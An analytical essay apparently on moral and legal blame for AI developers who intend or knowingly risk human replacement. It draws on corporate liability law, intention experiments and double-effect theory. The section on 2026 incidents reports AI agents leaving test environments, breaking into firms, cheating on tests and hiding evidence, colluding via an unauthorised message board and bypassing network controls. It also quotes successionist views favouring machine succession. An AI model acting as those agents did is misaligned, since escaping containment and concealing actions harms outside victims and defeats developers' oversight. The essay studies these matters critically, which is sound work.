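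Even with an accurate percentage, we would know little about what a company intends. Suppose one person in ten in the industry were a successionist, and companies filled boards of seven at random. About half of the boards would have at least one successionist, but only about one in 370 would have a successionist majority. Real boards are not random samples, and one person with enough votes can outweigh the rest. Larry Page, who is well known for his sympathy for digital successors, and his co-founder Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes between them at Google's parent company. By French's test, Page's opinion becomes Google's aim only if it enters the company's decisions. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), said that "we should not resist succession", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He had left Google DeepMind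 by then, so his remark is not evidence of what DeepMind wants.

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, explains that American courts hold a company responsible for what employees do in the course of their jobs for its benefit. A successionist engineer who secretly weakened a shutdown control so that machines could take over would hardly be acting for his employer's benefit, since his employer would lose control too. English law might be stricter if a senior manager did this. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that under section 250 a company can be liable even when it is the victim of its manager's crime.

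How a company treats such views is better evidence of what it intends than how many of its staff hold them. AI Frontiers reports that Michael Druggan, a former employee of Elon Musk's xAI, defended accelerationist ideas on social media and soon afterwards announced that he had lost his job over posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". This suggests that xAI did not want to be associated with those ideas. It is weaker evidence that the company rejected them, and a dismissal like this may teach other employees to keep quiet.

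### What charters show

None of the best-known AI companies has a charter that calls for human replacement. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to making sure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's stated corporate purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. These documents matter on French's account because a company's basic policies help determine what counts as its reason for acting.

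However, a charter can mislead. "Benefit" could include a handover in which people live comfortably with no say over their future, and a successionist might persuade herself that "humanity" includes its artificial descendants. A company may also stop following its charter without rewriting it. OpenAI's charter promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful and well-intentioned project that came close to building human-level AI first. If a company would never act on such a promise, the promise plays no part in its decisions.

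Charters may be better evidence of what a company foresaw. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that the last stage of AI development might become a race without enough time for safety precautions, so it can hardly claim that such a race was a surprise.

To establish a company's purpose, lawyers often examine how it designs its business. Just Security contrasts two American prosecutions. In 2014 prosecutors accused the delivery company FedEx of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings from officials. FedEx had served these pharmacies just as it served everyone else, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial. Staff at Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution, had removed explicit wording from advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own rules, and a jury convicted three Backpage executives. A company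 that sells a general-purpose model to hospitals and software firms, knowing the model may be dangerous, resembles FedEx. If it spent money on making the model hard to switch off when no customer had asked for that, it would start to look like an aimer.

### What the laboratories knew in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began when AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards left their test environment and reached the internet. They also broke into at least one other firm. Slabe describes the attacks as part of an effort to cheat on the test and hide the evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed it on the 16th, before OpenAI found on the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible.

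Anthropic then reviewed its own test records and found three intrusions it had not noticed. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. Anthropic said the test environments had not been sealed off "due to a misunderstanding". Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

Outsiders know little about what each employee had noticed. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the intrusions when they happened, so no court could find that the company knew of them, even by combining what its employees knew. But the company may have known the risk. When people misunderstand whether an environment is sealed, often someone had the right information and someone else acted on the wrong information. If one employee knew that the environment was not sealed and another knew how aggressively the model behaved, a judge who followed *Bank of New England* could tell a jury that Anthropic knew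 the risk, though most later courts would probably disagree. OpenAI's position before July is harder to defend, because the people running the test presumably knew that they had reduced the safeguards on agents whose task was to attack computers.

Neither company can claim the same ignorance about a second incident. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and said that what went wrong included agents communicating without authorisation and adopting one another's goals. When another of its agents got round its network controls in September, OpenAI could not say it had never imagined an agent doing so. Anthropic overlooked three intrusions, so it can no longer argue, as companies often do, that an absence of reported intrusions is good evidence that none has happened.

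Rivals also learned from these disclosures. OpenAI's trouble prompted Anthropic to check its records, and any laboratory that has read about both companies but still hasn't checked its own records is starting to resemble the people who choose not to find out.

The Bank of New England's behaviour after its last unreported withdrawal also counted against it. On 7 August 1984, law-enforcement officers told the bank that McDonough's transactions were reportable. It still had about a week to report his 31 July withdrawal on time, but did not. The appeals court allowed the jury to treat this as evidence of the bank's earlier attitude. By the same reasoning, what the laboratories do now will help to show how much they cared before July. The pauses in training that followed are some evidence in OpenAI's favour, though a quick return to the old way of testing would count against it.

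A break-in is a warning about further break-ins, but a much weaker warning about human replacement. Before Marjorie Knoller's dogs killed her neighbour in California, they had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs about thirty times. Those incidents were warnings of the kind of harm that followed. The laboratories have not had thirty warnings of an AI trying to take over the world. But an AI would probably have to escape its developers' control and avoid their attention before it could take over, and agents have now done both on a small scale. A developer whose estimate of the danger did not change between June and September should be able to explain why.

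Company heads sometimes say that nobody can predict what their systems will do. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said models are developing faster than people can anticipate and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". This may be true, but it doesn't help OpenAI much as a defence. A company whose head says this may not have foreseen the particular harm its systems cause, but it cannot claim to have believed that developing them was safe.

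### Knowledge that no employee has

The 2026 incidents also raise a problem that the judges in 1987 did not face. The court counted what the bank's employees knew, but at OpenAI the AI agents had the most direct information about the attack. About 1,200 of them had used an unauthorised message board, and around 700 took part. The evidence was in the company's own systems, but the law does not treat an AI agent as an employee, so in law the company did not know what the agents had recorded until a person read it.

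This gap will widen as companies give agents more of the work that people used to do. Fewer facts will then be known to any person, and a company could do more while legally knowing less. One remedy would be to treat a company as knowing anything in its records that it could have found with modest effort. That would be harsh if it covered every line in billions of pages of logs, but reasonable for records that a simple automatic search would have flagged as an attack on an outsider.

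Slabe discusses a broader solution from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat an AI's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls and benefits from it. Courts could infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour. Slabe doubts this would work well, because a pattern may be difficult and expensive to prove, and because the company would be guilty no matter how good its precautions were.

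He proposes a new offence that would not require proof of what the company knew. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system had caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Britain already has a similar offence for large organisations that fail to prevent fraud. American banks now face something similar, because it is a federal crime to willfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 in a case that centred on such a failure.

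Slabe's offence would suit cases like those of 2026, in which the harm was limited and the victims could give evidence. A company that wanted its agents to escape and one that had been careless about containing them would be guilty of the same offence, and a court would have to consider the difference in their aims at sentencing.

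## The chairman experiment: how people judge intended and accepted harm

Juries often decide whether a defendant intended a harm, so a case against an AI developer would depend partly on how ordinary people think about intention. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tested this with short invented stories, the best known of which is about a company chairman.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan public park one of two versions of a story. In one, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. In the other version, the programme helps the environment,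 and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally, although he had the same motive and foresaw the side effect just as clearly.

Knobe then tried a military story on 42 people. In one version, a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill sends a squad up it, knowing that the enemy will kill some of the soldiers and not caring. Of those who read this version, 77% said that he had intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire. In the other version, the same order happened to take the soldiers out of the line of fire, and 30% said that he had done so intentionally. The samples were small and came from one city, but the gap is wide and later studies have consistently found it.

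### Blame first, intention afterwards

Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the chairman and the lieutenant deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who gave higher scores were more likely to call the side effect intentional. He suggested that people may call bad side effects intentional more readily than good ones because they are more willing to blame than to praise.

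This is awkward for the doctrine of double effect, under which we first decide whether someone intended a harm and then use the answer to judge the act. If Knobe is right, people often disapprove of the act first and call the harm intentional as a result. Philosophers who cite common moral judgments to support the doctrine may then be citing judgments that people reached without considering intention.

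A defender can reply that "intentionally" covers more than aiming at a result. People who say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally may mean only that he did it knowingly and without reluctance, and may agree that the harm was not part of his plan. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) cites several experiments in which people rated a harm as more intentional when it was someone's means than when it was a side effect. So people still distinguish the two to some extent, even when they disapprove of the harm. Knobe himself warned that ordinary usage doesn't settle the question, and that a side effect might be unintentional even if most people call it intentional.

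Other researchers explain his result differently. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accepted that people use the word "intentionally" in this way but doubted that it tells us much about their concept of intentional action. They argued that denying that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally would sound like excusing him, so people who want to blame him say that he did. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, argued that people see the harm as a cost of the chairman's profit and think that we incur costs intentionally. In one of his stories, a man ordering a smoothie learns that the price has gone up by a dollar, says he doesn't care, and buys it. Most people say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but far fewer say that he intentionally got a free souvenir cup with the drink. Holton (2011), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, argued that knowingly breaking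 a norm is enough for breaking it intentionally, whereas someone follows a norm intentionally only if it guides him.

These explanations differ on how jurors would judge a developer who knowingly risks human replacement. If disapproval shapes judgments of intention, jurors appalled by the gamble will say that he brought about the disaster intentionally, and jurors who would welcome replacement will disagree. On Machery's account, it matters whether jurors see the danger as something accepted in order to get new medicines, which is how many developers describe it. On Holton's, jurors would ask whether there is a norm against exposing everyone to such a danger and whether the developer knew he was breaking it.

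Disapproval may also affect what people think someone knew. James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter found in 2010 that people are more willing to say someone knew about a side effect when it violates a norm. Later experiments confirmed this, though the size of the effect varies widely. A developer who pleads ignorance may therefore have more trouble convincing jurors who are already angry with him.

The chairman is an imperfect stand-in for the risk-taker. He says he doesn't care about the harm, which is practical indifference, while the risk-taker dreads it. The vice-president also tells him that the harm will happen, whereas the risk-taker knows only that it might.

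Certainty seems to affect judgments of intent less than one would expect. In 2012 Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley tested reactions to a story about an employer whose workman is electrocuted during an emergency repair. They varied the chance of injury that the employer foresaw from 3% to 100%. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) report in *The Language of Mens Rea* that 35% of the people who read a reckless version said the employer had acted intentionally, even when the foreseen chance was only 3%. Several developers have put the odds of an AI catastrophe above 3%. But Mueller and her colleagues also found that people rarely see an injury as intentional unless the employer knew how it would happen. Developers who fear AI seldom claim to know how it would replace humanity, so people may be less willing to say the developers intended it.

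### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Psychologists have tested the distinction behind double effect more directly by asking people whether someone may sacrifice one person to save five. In the most famous pair of stories, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one story, a bystander can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. In a typical result, 85% of people approve of switching the trolley and 12% approve of pushing the man.

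The push also involves laying hands on the victim, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that harming someone as a means is worse. To separate the two factors, researchers devised a pair of stories that differ only in whether the rescue depends on hitting the victim. The side track now loops back towards the five, and a man is standing on it. In one version, his body stops the trolley. In the other, a boulder behind him would stop it anyway, so his death is a side effect. John Mikhail found that 62% of people approved of diverting the trolley when the boulder would stop it, and 48% when the man's body was needed. Marc Hauser and colleagues found 72% and 56%. Two later studies, one of them by May, found no difference.

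In 2006, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Hauser compared people's judgments of many pairs of stories. People judged harm more severely when it was a means to an end rather than a side effect, but the difference was only 0.29 standard deviations. Most people could not cite this distinction when asked to justify their answers.

Feltz and May combined 101 published and unpublished studies covering 24,058 participants. For the studies that used a rating scale, the table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between judgments of harm as a means and harm as a side effect.

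| Who judged the stories | All studies | With personal contact | Without personal contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people judged each story | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| The same people judged both | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

A difference of 0.41 is modest. About 61% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had judged a harm as a means would be harsher than a randomly chosen person who had judged it as a side effect, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from almost zero to 0.8.

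Researchers disagree about why contact matters so much. The psychologist Joshua Greene thinks that typical acts of violence, which combine contact, action and harm as a means, set off a kind of mental alarm. On this view, people may hardly care about the distinction between means and side effects itself. Alternatively, a push may make it obvious that someone is using the victim. Feltz and May think the small difference that remains between judgments of means and side effects without contact is real. It also appears when nobody gets hurt, for example when someone uses another person's rare book to block a bleach spill that threatens five other books.

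Developers don't touch the people they endanger. If the public judged their training runs as people judge the stories without physical contact, it would probably think it worse to aim at replacement than to knowingly risk it, but not by much. However, Feltz and May counted only judgments about what someone ought to do, because earlier research suggested that people judge blame differently.

### Telling the legal grades apart

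American criminal law requires jurors to distinguish four guilty states of mind and assumes that most jurors can do so reliably, according to *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (2020). Shen, Hoffman and colleagues tested this assumption in *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011) with 1,326 people across the United States. They wrote thirty stories about a man called John who causes some harm. Each story had five versions, in which John caused the harm purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or without fault. Each participant read only one version of a story, so that the differences between versions would not be obvious.

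In one experiment, 201 people had the legal definitions in front of them and chose the one that fitted John's state of mind. They did well when he acted purposely or was blameless, but when he was reckless they called him knowing (42%) slightly more often than reckless (40%). Nine professors of criminal law had classified the same stories with 84% accuracy, so the stories were clear enough for experts to classify most of them correctly.

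Other participants rated how much John deserved punishment, from 0 to 9. They punished purposeful harm most and blameless harm least, as the Code's drafters would expect, but they treated knowledge and recklessness alike. The ratings for the two differed significantly in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those six, people punished recklessness more. Reading the definitions made no difference, and even people who were good at sorting the stories didn't punish knowledge much more than recklessness.

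One possible cause of the confusion was the wording. In the definition of recklessness, John "consciously disregards" a risk, which sounds bad. The definition of knowledge didn't include this phrase, even though someone who knows that he will cause harm disregards an even greater risk. Ginther and colleagues removed the phrase, simplified the definitions and repeated the test with new participants.

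| John's state of mind | Correct, Shen and colleagues | Correct, Ginther and colleagues | Average punishment after rewording (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | 81% | 5.7 |
| Knowing | 50% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Reckless | 40% | 47% | 4.8 |
| Negligent | 48% | 63% | 3.4 |
| Blameless | 88% | 78% | 1.4 |

People got better at recognizing recklessness, but they still punished it almost exactly as they punished knowledge. In further experiments, for a total of 1,613 participants, Ginther and colleagues also changed the words that described John's thoughts. People again sorted the two states of mind better without punishing them differently. Ginther and colleagues infer that people see no clear moral difference between knowledge and recklessness, at least when the question is whether John foresaw a result.

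Paul Robinson and John Darley had found the opposite in the 1990s, when people assigned more liability for harm that someone caused knowingly. But they showed each participant every version of the same story, which makes the changed detail obvious. Shen and colleagues' method is closer to a trial, where jurors judge one defendant. Some of Shen's reckless stories described John as not caring, or the harm as "very likely", so John might have received less punishment if he had seemed less callous and taken a smaller risk.

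The mistakes could add years to a defendant's sentence. In Colorado at the time, a knowing killing carried a compulsory prison sentence of 16 to 48 years, while a reckless one carried two to six years with no compulsory prison term. If English jurors applying *Woollin* think like these Americans, they may see little difference between a developer who is 99% sure of disaster and one who thinks it 70% likely.

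The difference may still exist in the mind of the person who acts. In 2017 Iris Vilares and colleagues scanned people's brains while they decided whether to carry a suitcase that might contain contraband. Sometimes the participants were certain that it did, and sometimes they knew only that there was a risk. A machine-learning program could distinguish the two states from the scans with high accuracy, though its success depended on the size of the risk and how much the person knew about it. This was a laboratory proof of principle, and no scan can recover what a developer believed when he started a training run last year. The participants were also judging what was already in a suitcase rather than a future result.

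### How a jury might see the two developers

In Ginther and colleagues' ratings, purposeful harm scored 0.9 points higher than reckless harm, and reckless harm scored 1.4 points higher than negligent harm. If people judged AI developers the same way, they would give the most punishment to those who intended harm. But they would place those who knowingly risked it closer to that group than to those who never noticed the danger, so good intentions might not earn the risk-takers much sympathy.

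The experimenters told participants what John was thinking, but a real jury would have to work out a developer's thoughts from emails, test reports and his actions. Jurors also generally give a yes-or-no answer about a single state of mind. *Contrasting Guilty Minds* investigates whether lay people interpret words such as "knowingly" differently when they appear alongside other terms. The public can hear about both developers at once, so it might see a sharper contrast between them than a jury trying only one.

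These findings don't settle who is in fact worse. Shen and colleagues caution that how people judge is never by itself a reason to judge that way, and that legislators may have good reasons to keep a distinction that jurors find difficult. The trolley results also give some reason to distrust popular judgment, since few people would say on reflection that a killing is much worse because the killer touched the victim. The large gap between the switch and the push is therefore poor evidence for double effect. The smaller gap that remains without contact is better evidence, though it may reflect a widely shared mistake. The argument that the aimer is more dangerous because she has a reason to get around an off-switch doesn't depend on these intuitions.

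Knobe's result makes it hard to use a survey to show that the risk-taker is as bad as the aimer. Suppose most people said that both developers would replace humanity "intentionally". If people use that word partly to express blame, their answer would reflect how strongly they condemn the risk-taker, and we would still need an argument that he deserves the blame.

The stakes in these experiments were also far smaller than in human replacement. The most serious harms in Shen and colleagues' stories were deaths and serious injuries, and people's punishment ratings rose with the harm. If someone gave both developers the maximum rating of 9 because everyone might die, the ratings would not show any difference that person saw between them.

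## Two chances of extinction: one intended, one accepted

Two developers who impose the same risk of extinction differ only in their aims. Real developers will seldom impose the same risk, and one who intends extinction may be less dangerous than one who only accepts the risk.

Suppose the aimer plans to replace humanity by having her system kill everyone. She is short of money and talent, so the plan has only a 1% chance of working, and if it fails nobody gets hurt. The risk-taker runs a much stronger company. His system has a 25% chance of killing everyone by accident, the same figure that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave in 2025 for the chance of AI going very badly. Both know their odds. With eight billion people alive, the expected deaths are 80 million from her project and two billion from his.

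If only expected deaths mattered, his act would be 25 times as bad as hers. Anyone who thinks hers is worse must believe that her intention outweighs that difference, and the table shows three ways it might.

| How intention counts | Her wrong, in expected deaths | His wrong | Hers is greater if |
|---|---|---|---|
| It multiplies the harm by *m* | 80 million × *m* | 2 billion | *m* is more than 25 |
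| It adds a fixed amount *a* | 80 million + *a* | 2 billion | *a* is worth more than 1.92 billion deaths |
| It brings the act under an absolute ban | More than any number of unintended deaths | 2 billion | A 1% chance is enough to trigger the ban |

### Counting intention 25 times

If intention multiplies the harm, the number of people in danger doesn't affect which act is worse. Suppose the two systems threatened only eight passengers in a lift. Her act would amount to 0.08 expected deaths and his to two, so the multiplier would still have to exceed 25 for her act to be worse. That figure is his probability divided by hers, so if he cut his risk to 3%, a multiplier above three would be enough. People who say that extinction is too big for intentions to matter therefore can't be relying on this model.

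Cases where the deaths are certain make it easier to judge whether intention could count that much. A multiplier of 25 implies that a terror bomber who kills one child does as much wrong as a tactical bomber who knowingly kills 25. If either raid would bring the same advantage, a commander would have to kill 24 children as a side effect rather than one on purpose. Some defenders of double effect might accept this, but many would probably hesitate at numbers well below 24.

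Philosophers consider larger multipliers elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a theory on which someone may kill an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others, which in effect counts killing as 1,000 times worse than letting die. If intention had that much weight, the aimer's act would be worse even if her chance of success were one in 3,000. But both developers would be killing people, not letting them die, so any extra weight on killing applies to both.

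### Adding a fixed amount

Intention might instead add a separate wrong. If trying to kill people adds a wrong as bad as ten deaths, however many people are in danger and however poor the chances of killing them, then in the lift the aimer's act would be about five times as bad as the risk-taker's. With 42 people in danger, it would be slightly worse. With eight billion, the equivalent of ten extra deaths would make almost no difference, so on this model enormous stakes do make the distinction negligible.

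For the act of the person who aims at extinction to remain worse, the wrong added by intent would have to equal that of 1.92 billion deaths. Since this amount is the same for every attempt, a man who tried to poison his neighbour would then do more wrong than someone who recklessly killed a billion people.

More plausibly, she wrongs each person she tries to kill. The added wrong then grows with the number of her targets, and only has to equal about a quarter of a death for each of them. But it still doesn't depend on how dangerous she is. A man who stuck pins in a globe, believing this would kill everyone on Earth, would do as much wrong as a developer who really exposed everyone to a 24% chance of death. It is hard to believe his act is that wrong, even if his wish is as ugly as the aimer's.

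### What would trigger an absolute ban

Some philosophers hold that nobody may ever kill innocent people as an end or a means, whatever good it would do. Such a ban seems to settle the comparison without weighing probabilities, except that someone who aims at extinction will probably fail. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked what such a ban implies for someone who is unsure whether her act falls under it. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) describes three possible answers. The ban might apply if there is any chance of a forbidden killing, only if the killing is certain, or once the chance passes some threshold.

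If the ban required certainty, it would hardly ever apply. An aimer with a 99.9% chance of killing everyone would escape it.

If any chance were enough, the ban would cover the aimer, but it might cover everybody else too, since almost any act has some tiny chance of killing an innocent person. Defenders of double effect reply that the ban concerns only what people intend, and that someone who drives a friend to the airport can be certain he doesn't intend to run anybody over. Jackson and Smith doubted that people can be certain of their own intentions. A developer who believes he only wants new medicines might unconsciously wish to see humanity end. Huemer thinks the ban could avoid this difficulty by covering only conscious intentions. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, thinks the difficulty rests on a misunderstanding, because whether someone obeys a rule depends on what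 he intentionally does, not on what he believes about himself.

So far the ban seems to work, and under it the aimer acts wrongly whether her chance of causing extinction is 1% or one in a trillion. Huemer's more serious objection concerns people who intend to harm someone but don't know whether the victim is innocent. The aimer can't claim that uncertainty, because humanity includes hundreds of millions of small children. But she might be unsure whether what she intends is a killing.

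Suppose she plans to scan everyone's brain, run the scans as software and discard the bodies. She thinks there is a 90% chance that people would survive as software, and a 10% chance that the scan would kill them and leave only copies. She intends every step. If the ban applies whenever there is any chance of killing, it also forbids general anaesthesia, since nobody can be certain that the person who wakes up is the one who went under. If it applies only when killing is certain, it permits her plan, because nobody will ever be certain about this. So the ban needs a threshold between the two.

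Jackson and Smith showed that a threshold can allow two acts separately but forbid them together. Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He may do so if the skier is a murderer, but not if the skier is unaware of the danger. Suppose the ban applies when the chance that he is killing an innocent skier exceeds 10%, and that each skier has an independent 6% chance of being innocent. The marksman may shoot either one, but he may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 11.6%. It seems absurd that this could depend on whether he uses one bullet or two. An aimer could exploit the same flaw if the ban began at 1%. She could launch ten independent projects, each with a 0.9% chance of ending humanity, and have an 8.6% chance of succeeding without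 any single project breaking the rule.

One response is to apply the limit to the risk that each potential victim faces. Then the marksman may shoot both skiers, since neither faces more than a 6% risk of being killed while innocent. Huemer replies with the case of Joe, a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities and destroy that city with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians. If the limit is 10% per person, Joe may not shoot the brother but may launch the missile. The rule has the same problem with extinction, because a 1% chance of killing everyone puts each person at the same risk as a 1% chance of killing that person alone.

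Another repair caps the value of whatever is weighed against the ban. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, saving lives adds at most 100 points, however many lives there are, while killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Nobody may then kill an innocent person for certain to save others, but someone may take up to a 10% risk of killing one person if enough lives depend on it. The cap has a strange result if the ban covers only intended killing and accidental deaths together subtract at most 100 points. The risk-taker's 25% chance of ending humanity then subtracts 25 points, which is less than the 30 subtracted for a 3% chance of murdering one stranger.

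Huemer's own remedy is to give up absolute bans. A killing would have a large but finite weight, and a chance of killing would have that weight multiplied by its probability. This brings back the multiplier, so the aimer's low odds again count in her favour.

Tenenbaum rejects multiplication, at least for people who think that morality consists of rules about acts. He imagines driving a truck of food to a famine across farmland where children he cannot see may be playing. If the children are on holiday and likely to be there, he must not go. If it is harvest time and their parents strictly keep them away, he must go. He thinks a change in the risk can turn one kind of act into another. "Do not kill" is one rule, "do not endanger people's lives except for a very significant good" is another, and trivial risks fall under a third, more permissive rule.

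This account explains well why the two developers seem to be doing different things. She is trying to kill everyone, and he is gravely endangering everyone. But it gives no way to rank the two acts when both break a rule.

### When a disaster is large enough

Many people who reject absolute bans still think that killing an innocent person is wrong even when it would save two or three others. The legal philosopher Michael Moore took this view in 1989 and called himself a threshold deontologist. He held that such acts are wrong even if they do more good than harm, but become permissible when the good is great enough, especially when they prevent something horrible.

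If that is right, the number of expected deaths decides what is permissible once enough lives are at stake. Suppose a government could stop the risk-taker only by giving his computers to the aimer, whose rival project would then replace his. Helping someone who wants to kill everyone is normally wrong, but here it would reduce expected deaths by 1.92 billion, and a threshold deontologist could hardly refuse on principle.

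Another legal philosopher, Larry Alexander, objected that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", as *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) summarises his worry. Someone who forbids killing one person to save 999 but allows it to save 1,000 should be able to explain what the last person changed. Alexander also noticed that if 999 people were in danger, a rescuer could endanger one more to make the killing permissible. These are real problems for anyone setting a threshold, but they matter less here because two billion deaths would exceed any threshold that people have seriously proposed.

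An aimer might appeal to the threshold herself, claiming that her machines would do enough good to justify the killing. But the exception was meant for harming a few people to save many, and when the harm would fall on everyone, there is no larger group to save. If 1,000 lives must be at stake for each one taken, a 1% chance of killing everyone could be justified only by saving 80 billion people, ten times as many as are alive, so she would have to count beings who do not exist yet. Moore's exception also applies most clearly to preventing horrors, and the absence of happy machines from the galaxy is not a horror.

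The risk-taker doesn't need an exception if his good reasons are proportionate to the danger. But his system has a 25% chance of killing everyone. To balance the expected deaths, it would have to prevent about 2.7 billion premature deaths if it didn't kill everyone, roughly the number of people who die in 44 years. A cure for ageing might do that. Some people would deny that any benefit could be proportionate, since the gamble risks the existence of everyone who might enjoy it.

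Whichever is right, he almost certainly fails the proportionality condition at these odds, and the aimer fails double effect because of her intention. The doctrine separates permissible from impermissible acts, so it does not distinguish between two developers who both have to stop. To this extent the stakes do outweigh the distinction. The distinction could matter again if both risks were tiny, because good reasons might then justify his risk but not hers.

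### Why her aim might still matter

The aimer may try again after a failure, because people keep planning for what they intend, and the 1% covers only her current project. If the risk-taker gambled once and retired, she would need 29 independent attempts at 1% to pass his 25%. If she learned enough from each failure to double her chance of success, she would need only five. She would also have to stay free and find money for every attempt, whereas his successes would pay for his next system. One more gamble like his first would raise his total risk to about 44%.

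Her act also expresses a judgement that people are worth less than what would replace them. The risk-taker makes no such claim, which seems a real moral difference. But taking a risk can express a low regard for people too. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that a wrongful killing is worse the more likely the killer thought it was to happen, because accepting a higher risk undervalues the victim more and shows more clearly that the killer is disposed to harm him. Someone who accepts a 25% chance of killing everyone for the sake of a product would presumably have accepted 10% or 20% as well. His neighbours can reasonably take that as a judgement about their worth, even if he would never say so.

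Offered a 1% chance of being killed by someone who hates them or a 25% chance of dying because of someone who would be terribly sorry, nearly everybody would take the first. This suggests that contempt like hers does far less harm than a large risk of death, but it doesn't quite show that it is less wrong. A woman might rather lose £20 to her brother than £500 to a stranger, and still think that her brother had treated her worse.

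Blame may also scale differently from wrongness. A poisoner who endangers a thousand people is not obviously a hundred times as wicked as one who endangers ten. If blame grows more slowly than danger, the aimer's intention could make her the more blameworthy of the two even if it multiplies her blame by less than 25. An official who could stop only one of them could therefore consistently blame her more but stop him.

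How much more we should blame someone who intends extinction than someone who knowingly risks it depends on why the risk-taker goes ahead. Suppose he releases a system with a 25% chance of killing everyone. If he has good evidence that a rival would otherwise release one with a 40% chance, he is trying to save people, and the person who intends extinction is far more to blame. If he does it to get rich, he knows what may happen as well as that person does. The remaining difference is that he would be glad to get rich without killing anyone, which counts for something but matters little to the people he endangers.

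### If the successors were worth having

These figures include only the deaths of people now alive. Many successionists would count differently, because they think a good enough successor would make up for much of the loss.

The now closed Future of Humanity Institute, where Nick Bostrom worked, sometimes separated two kinds of danger, according to AI Frontiers. "X-risk" was the danger to intelligent life that began on Earth, including machines, and "hx-risk" was the danger to human beings. If people vanished and happy machines spread through the galaxy, only the second kind of disaster would have happened. A developer who thinks this way might put x-risk at 5% and hx-risk at 25%, if he expects a worthy AI to survive in four of every five disasters that kill everybody. A developer's estimate of the risk is therefore ambiguous unless he says which kind he means.

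Total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, could conclude that the aimer's 1% chance of extinction is a chance of something good. Richard Sutton reached a similar verdict for reasons that have more to do with intelligence than happiness. Asked about human extinction, he said that if people really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". On a view like this, extinction is not a harm, so multiplying the harm by 25 or 1,000 makes no difference.

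For anyone who thinks killing wrongs the people who die, the successor's merits don't affect the comparison, which is still 80 million expected deaths against two billion.

Many people's views lie somewhere between these. Suppose someone thinks that losing humanity's whole future would be nine times as bad as the deaths. If the aimer's machines preserved everything valuable in that future and the risk-taker's rogue system preserved none of it, his disaster would be ten times as bad as hers. An intended harm would then have to count more than 250 times as much as a knowingly risked one for her act to be worse. The more weight someone gives the future relative to the people alive now, the better the aimer looks compared with a careless developer, provided she can tell a worthy AI from an unworthy one.

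Even total utilitarians should find it hard to justify killing everyone, though. In a paper that AI Frontiers criticises, Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of the world's resources and people keep the other 0.01%. If that is possible, killing everyone gains the machines at most 0.01% more. To justify it, the aimer would have to show that people, if left alive, would get in the way and deprive the machines of far more than that.

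AI Frontiers recommends a rival theory, Eigenism, which holds that people should care more about others the more closely connected they are. On this theory, most people should care more about their children than about any machine. They might still have some reason to care about AI systems that learned from human writing, in which case the harm would be slightly smaller if those systems survived us.

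### Blame with nobody left

If either system killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame its builder. The builder would still deserve blame, just as a man who kills the only other person on an island is guilty even though no one will ever accuse him. Kant thought that if the people of an island agreed to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they should first execute the last murderer in their prison. Extinction wouldn't leave time to punish the builder, so people have to blame the builder beforehand.

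Waiting for the outcome before judging the risk-taker would also bias the judgment. Imagine four worlds in which he goes ahead. On average, everyone dies in one of them, and people get their new medicines in the other three. Only those three have anyone left to judge him, so the only developers ever judged are those whose gambles succeeded. The survivors may decide that he was right. Their survival is some evidence that the danger was smaller than he thought, but they could also have survived if the odds were exactly what he believed.

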